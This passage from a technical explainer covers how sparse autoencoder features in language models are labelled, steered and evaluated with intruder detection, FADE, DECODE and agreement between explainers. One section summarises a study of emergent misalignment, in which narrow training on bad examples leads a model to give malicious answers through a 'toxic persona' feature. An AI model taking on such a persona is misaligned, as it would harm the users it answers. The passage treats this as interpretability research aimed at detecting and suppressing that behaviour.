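Steering with even a suitable feature may work only under certain conditions. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* reproduced basic steering results with public SAEs for Llama 3.1, but the outcome depended heavily on the layer, steering strength and context. It also reported difficulty distinguishing features with similar subjects. A demonstration with one prompt at one strength is therefore weak evidence for a label.

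Neurons can also be useful for steering. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons using the contexts that activate them, their automated labels and the output of the J-lens, and found that these neurons steered models about as well as trained methods. This fits the results of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, but Shone and Dunlap's study doesn't show how much each kind of evidence contributed.

### How strong steering can mislead

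Steering far beyond a feature's normal range can produce effects that the feature never has in practice. If a feature's activation is usually between 0 and 10, its behaviour at 100 may be weak evidence of what it does in ordinary text.

Greatly increasing a feature's activation can suggest the wrong label, partly because feature directions overlap. Suppose the direction of a feature for courtroom language has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with a direction for anger. At an activation of 5, the feature adds 1 unit along the anger direction, which may have no visible effect. At 100 it adds 20, and the model may start writing angry speeches. A researcher could then conclude that the feature represents conflict, although the model had never used it that way.

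The effect of amplifying a feature could also depend on the prompt. Paulo and colleagues amplified features in passages where they were about to fire anyway, which shows their effect in their usual surroundings. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used open prompts and amplified features at every token, which shows what they do when nothing else in the text supports them. For example, amplifying the feature for phrases like "trade war" might well produce text about soldiers and tanks after "I think".

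Setting a feature to zero avoids extreme values, but it needs some care. An SAE doesn't reconstruct the model's activations perfectly, so replacing them with the reconstruction changes the output even if the researcher leaves every feature alone. Paulo and colleagues solve this by adding the reconstruction error back. If the feature has activation f and decoder column d, the model continues with

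h′ = h − f · d

so the only change is the removal of the feature's own contribution. The effect of removal can still be small for a feature that matters, for instance if other features supply the same information.

A convincing steering result should appear at moderate strength and grow gradually as the strength increases. Steering with random features at the same divergence should not produce it. The result is more convincing if removing the feature from text where it fires naturally has the opposite effect.

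### A safety case: the "persona" features

OpenAI used contexts and steering together in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, makes a model give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The researchers ran an SAE on GPT-4o before and after such training to find features whose activation had risen, then tested whether these features influenced the model's behaviour.

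The most important feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others responded to sarcasm or satire, including satirical bad advice. On this evidence alone, "quotations from villains" would be a reasonable label for the first feature. A safety team that saw it fire could easily have ignored it, since a model has to process such quotations in crime novels and histories of war.

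Steering showed that the feature influences how the model behaves. When the researchers amplified it in the original GPT-4o, the model gave misaligned answers even without the harmful training. The misaligned models gave fewer such answers when the researchers suppressed the feature. OpenAI called it a "toxic persona" feature.

The contexts were still needed to distinguish the features. Amplifying the sarcasm features also made the model more misaligned, so labels based only on this effect would have been much the same for all of them. The contexts show that one feature is connected with villainous characters and others with a mocking tone, which could help explain why a model trained on bad advice begins to behave badly in general.

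The label "persona" is slightly stronger than these experiments support. Steering shows that the feature makes misaligned answers more likely, but a feature that only promoted hostile content could do the same without the model taking on a character. In similar experiments, a reasoning model sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning, which is some separate evidence for the stronger reading. A further test would be whether the steered model keeps the same character across questions that give it no occasion to be hostile.

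## Finding out whether the feature, the label or the test is at fault

A label can fail a test because of a problem with the feature, the label itself or the test. Suppose a label scores 0.55 on detection, hardly better than chance. The feature may fire on texts that have nothing in common. Or the texts may share a pattern that the explainer missed, or one that people can recognise but can't describe in a short phrase. The label may also be good, and the scorer may have failed.

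The score depends on the feature, the explainer and the scorer, so it can't show which one is at fault. Researchers can find out by changing one part at a time. If a second label for the same feature scores 0.85 on the same texts, the first label was at fault. If features with a known meaning also score 0.55, the problem is probably the test. To check whether the feature has a pattern, researchers can run the test without a label.

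### Looking for a pattern without a label

In intruder detection, a person or a language model is given several texts that activate a feature and one that does not, and has to pick the odd one out. The test uses no label, so a high score suggests that the activating texts have something recognisable in common, even if no explainer has managed to describe it.

In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used five texts of 32 tokens each. Four activated the feature and the fifth, the intruder, activated other features, so guessing would identify the intruder 20% of the time. The four activating texts came from the same decile of activation strength. Paulo and Belrose marked the tokens on which the feature fired in those four texts, and marked random tokens in the intruder.

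The researchers did the task themselves for 56 features of SAEs for SmolLM2-135M. They were right 65% of the time on average and 78% of the time for the strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the features in much the same order, with a Spearman correlation of 0.85. For the conference version, Paulo and Belrose (2026) expanded the sample to 105 features and got similar results, with an average of 64% and a correlation with Claude of 0.83.

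The human scores for single features are rough, because most rest on only 10 to 20 trials. With ten trials, a feature with no pattern would score 30% or more about a third of the time. The judge also has to be good enough. Llama 3.1 8B was right only 27% of the time, and its scores correlated with the human scores at 0.52, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 for stronger models.

In a variant of the task, all five texts activate the feature, but one comes from a different decile of activation strength. If features meant the same thing at every strength, the judge could only guess, and would be right 20% of the time. When the odd text came from the weakest decile and the other four from the strongest, Llama 3.1 70B found it 51% of the time, so for many features the strongest contexts share something that the weakest lack. With one strong text among four weak ones, it did worse than chance, at 13%,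 perhaps because the strong text looked like the clearest example of the pattern.

### A judge that could not answer

In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) give the clearest example of a faulty test. They used intruder detection on Boltz-1, which predicts the structure of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, so the features fire on positions in the chain instead of words.

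In an early pilot, every feature scored near chance, so the researchers tested 20 features that each respond to one kind of amino acid and should have been easy. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.17 on these. The researchers had limited its answers to 16 tokens, and their program often couldn't find a usable answer in them. With a limit of 512 tokens, the score rose to 0.97. Without this check, the low scores in the pilot would have looked like evidence that the model's features had no pattern.

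Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.86 even with the short limit, because it tended to reply with just the number the program expected. A large gap between two judges can therefore come from the format of their answers. As a control, the researchers gave the judge five texts from five different features, so there was no pattern to find. It scored 0.17, close to chance.

Testing the judge on known features only shows that it can recognise their kind of pattern. On 141 other features, the judge was right 34.3% of the time, compared with 36.3% for a simple rule based only on the marked amino acids. When the intruder's marks were mostly on the same amino acid as the others', the judge did no better than guessing. Similarly, if a feature fires on "the" in text about machine learning and the intruder has a different word marked, the judge could pick the intruder without noticing the subject. Testing whether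 the judge notices the subject requires an intruder with "the" marked in some other kind of text.

As in fuzzing, marks can reveal the answer. When Jedryszek and Crook placed random marks in the intruder, a rule that used only the marks' positions scored 0.804. The score fell to 0.204 when they copied the marks from another activating text instead. Paulo and Belrose also used random marks, which may have helped their judges too.

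A feature can have a pattern and still get a low intruder score. One Boltz-1 feature scored 0.42, below the pass mark of 0.5, but its activations on the two amino acids that typically hold zinc were at known zinc-binding sites about six times as often as expected by chance.

### Whether a feature needs a name

Paulo and Belrose reject the assumption that an interpretable feature must have a meaning that fits into a few words. In 2025 they called a feature interpretable if a person can "intuitively" understand its meaning and so tell activating texts from others. Their 2026 definition requires only that a person can tell the texts apart, without having to produce an explanation. One argument for this view is that a score based on labels also depends on the explainer's prompt and the number of examples it is given, which have nothing to do with the feature. Another is that people can recognise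 things they can't define, such as a friend's handwriting.

One argument for requiring a name is that people need it to use the feature. The judge in an intruder test has four activating texts for comparison, but someone who reads an alert or searches for a feature to steer usually has only the label. Others can also test whether a name is accurate. Jedryszek and Crook checked the descriptions of the 17 features that had passed their intruder test. All 17 were right about the amino acid, but claims about its surroundings held in only 11 of 16 testable cases. One description said that a feature fires on leucine or isoleucine at the end of a helix, a spiral shape in proteins. The feature does fire on those two amino acids, but no more often at the end of a helix than elsewhere.

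Both sides could accept a new word for the feature. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that models have concepts people have no words for, and that researchers should coin words that are precise but still reusable. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words into a model from examples of a concept, without changing its other parameters. They asked the model what each word meant, then tested whether putting its description in a prompt produced the same behaviour. Some descriptions that worked contained words that people would probably think unrelated to the concept. A label could likewise help a language model predict when a feature activates and still mislead a human reader.

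Intruder detection is enough for comparing SAEs, because the comparison doesn't require labels. A feature that somebody wants to monitor or steer needs a description, even if it takes a paragraph and several examples. The structured language of *Semantic Regexes* may suit patterns that are awkward to express in prose.

### Four measures for one label

If the activating texts do have a pattern, the next step is to find out what is wrong with the label. FADE, the evaluation method by Puri and colleagues, uses four measures for this. Two of them came up earlier. Clarity tests whether texts written from the label activate the feature, and purity tests whether strongly activating texts fit the label.

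The third, responsiveness, uses the same formula as clarity but compares natural texts that fit the label with natural texts that don't. The fourth, faithfulness, tests the feature's effect on output. The researchers set the feature to several strengths, have the model continue 50 texts and record the share R of continuations that contain the labelled concept:

faithfulness = max(R_max − R_0, 0) / (1 − R_0)

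R_0 is the share of continuations in which the concept appears with the feature at zero, and R_max is the highest share at any strength. If the concept appears in 10% of continuations with the feature at zero and in 55% at the best strength, faithfulness is (0.55 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.5.

A good feature can have a bad label, as one feature of Gemma 2 2B does. Its label describes the token "self" in object-oriented programming. Responsiveness is 0.93 and purity is 0.81, so the feature is clearly related to "self". But clarity is low, because the feature fires only on some uses of "self" and the label doesn't specify which. This error probably doesn't show up in natural texts because Puri and colleagues chose some of them for their strong activations, which favours the uses of "self" that the feature responds to.

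In another case, the feature itself was hard to describe. A published label for a neuron of Llama 3.1 8B lists names such as "Bryson" and "Brianna", and its simulation score is 0.77. Its clarity and responsiveness are also good, but its purity is almost zero. The neuron also responds to "is" in some contexts and to certain patterns in code, so no short label about one subject could cover it.

The corpus can also be at fault. Puri and colleagues split their text into sentences, which removed the line breaks. An explainer given only these unrelated sentences labelled a line-break feature "Mathematical expressions and significant numerical values". Neuronpedia's contexts include the line breaks, but its label for the feature, about function definitions in programming, is also wrong.

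FADE can also help distinguish faults in labels from faults in features on a larger scale. For an SAE with 16,384 features, average clarity was 0.43 with Neuronpedia's labels and 0.57 with new ones by Puri and colleagues. Purity rose from 0.60 to 0.69. The SAE and the test were the same, so the improvement came from the labels. But Puri and colleagues had used FADE to refine their prompts, which gives their labels an advantage on this test.

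### Sorting 16,384 features

FADE leaves researchers to interpret the scores. Kim and colleagues built DECODE to help people diagnose every feature of an SAE, and tried it on 16,384 features from layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Each feature had labels from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and each label had scores for fuzzing, detection and embedding.

DECODE also measures how much the three labels agree. It splits them into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings. A group counts fully if all three explainers contributed to it, half if two did, and not at all if only one did. For example, if each label has two phrases, and one from each falls into the same group while the other three match nothing, the agreement is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

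Three interpretability experts each used the system for about two hours. They compared pairs of similar features, judged whether the labels fitted the activating texts and looked for the cause when a label didn't fit. Each expert assigned final categories to between 85 and 106 features by hand, and classifiers trained on that expert's decisions sorted the rest.

| Category | Meaning | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
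|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 57 | 18 | 42 |
| Well-explained | The labels fit the activating texts | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Missed syntax | The labels omit a surface pattern, such as a shared prefix | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed context | The labels omit a shared subject or tone | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Noisy activation | The activating texts have no coherent pattern | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |

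All three experts found that noisy activation was by far the most common failure, at 43% to 46% of features. Kim and colleagues conclude that most failures come from the SAE, so better prompts for the explainer would not fix them.

That conclusion needs some caution, because "noisy" means that an expert saw no pattern in the activating texts. The expert would also see no pattern if the feature were best described by its effect on the output, and Kim and colleagues accept that such features may need their own category. One expert also said that surface patterns were easy to overlook, so a feature with such a pattern could be labelled "noisy" by mistake. DECODE has no category for a faulty test.

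The exact counts are unreliable because the classifiers produced over 99% of them. One of the researchers, with help from Claude Opus 4.8, prepared reference answers for the 233 features that at least one expert had categorised by hand. The table compares different sets of decisions with these answers, using the F1 score averaged over the five categories.

| Source of the categories | Average F1 |
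|---|---|
| Fixed rules based on the scores | 0.36 |
| One expert, with the classifier's decisions | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| One expert's decisions by hand | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| The classifiers' decisions alone | 0.23 to 0.29 |
| All three experts combined | 0.62 |

The combined result, which looks much better than a single expert's, applies only to features that somebody had examined by hand. For the other 16,000 or so, the classifiers' result is the better guide, although the reference set contains unusually many difficult features.

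The fixed rules classed only 10% of the noisy features as noisy and 58% as well-explained, while the experts recognised 67% to 87% of them as noisy. An acceptable score is therefore weak evidence that a feature has a clear pattern.

Comparing features side by side revealed errors that the scores could not. One feature fired on words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but another fired on "state". Although each label looked right on its own, the expert classed the pair as incoherent splitting, which is closely related to feature absorption.

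The agreed phrases could also influence the experts. For one feature, the explainers had settled on "missing". An expert who read this phrase before the texts found few examples of it and decided that the labels needed revision, but reversed the decision after noticing phrases like "citation omitted". This expert reversed two other decisions in the same way, while the two experts who read the texts first reversed none. Kim and colleagues recommend reading the texts before the labels.

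### When explainers agree

DECODE treats agreement between explainers as a sign that a label is reliable, much as social scientists have several people code the same interview. This works if the coders make different mistakes, but language models often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

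Agreement between two explainers is weaker evidence that a label is right when the same contexts mislead both. Suppose each explainer mislabels 30 of 100 features, and their labels match whenever both are right. If their errors are independent, both are right about 49 features and both are wrong about nine. If a third of those nine pairs of wrong labels match, three of the 52 matching pairs are wrong, or 6%. If misleading contexts instead make both explainers fail on the same 30 features, and 60% of their wrong labels match, 18 of the 88 matching pairs are wrong, or 20%.

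Explainers are likely to make the same mistakes about a feature, because they often read similar contexts, which can mislead them all in the same way. Using a different kind of judge may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with models that only choose between fixed answers. The two kinds agreed with each other more than with human ratings, and they made many of the same mistakes. Shared training is one possible reason, but the human raters also disagreed among themselves.

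The intruder tests show a similar pattern. Scores from strong language models mostly had correlations of 0.85 to 0.90 with each other, but only 0.76 to 0.83 with human scores. The human scores came from far fewer trials, which lowers their correlation with any other scores, so the gap isn't clear evidence that the models share a bias.

Agreement between explainers is more convincing when they have different evidence. One could read contexts from a news corpus, another could read contexts from a forum, and a third could read the words that the feature promotes. DECODE does this to a small extent, because its Llama labels come from different inputs than the labels it takes from Neuronpedia. The control with random sets of excerpts, suggested earlier for a single explainer, would also show how often several explainers agree when there is nothing to find. Agreement still can't replace a test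 on new text, which could show that all the explainers are wrong.

### From symptom to next check

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Features with a known meaning also score near chance | The scorer or the software failed | Read the raw answers and check the length limit |
| Known features score well, but this one does badly on both intruder detection and label scores | There is no visible pattern, or it lies in the output or in earlier text | Read longer contexts, then amplify the feature |
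| Intruder detection is good, but the label scores badly | The explainer missed the pattern | Have another explainer write a label from different contexts |
| Intruder detection is good, but every label scores badly | The pattern resists a short description | Give the scorer a longer label or examples |
| Texts written from the label fail, but natural activating texts fit it | The label is too broad, or the feature skips part of the concept | Test each part of the concept, and look for similar features that fire on the missed texts |
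| Texts written from the label work, but many activating texts don't fit it | The label is too narrow, or the feature has several meanings | Group the texts that don't fit and label each group |
| The explainers agree, but the label fails on new text | The explainers share a mistake | Have a person read the contexts before seeing any label |
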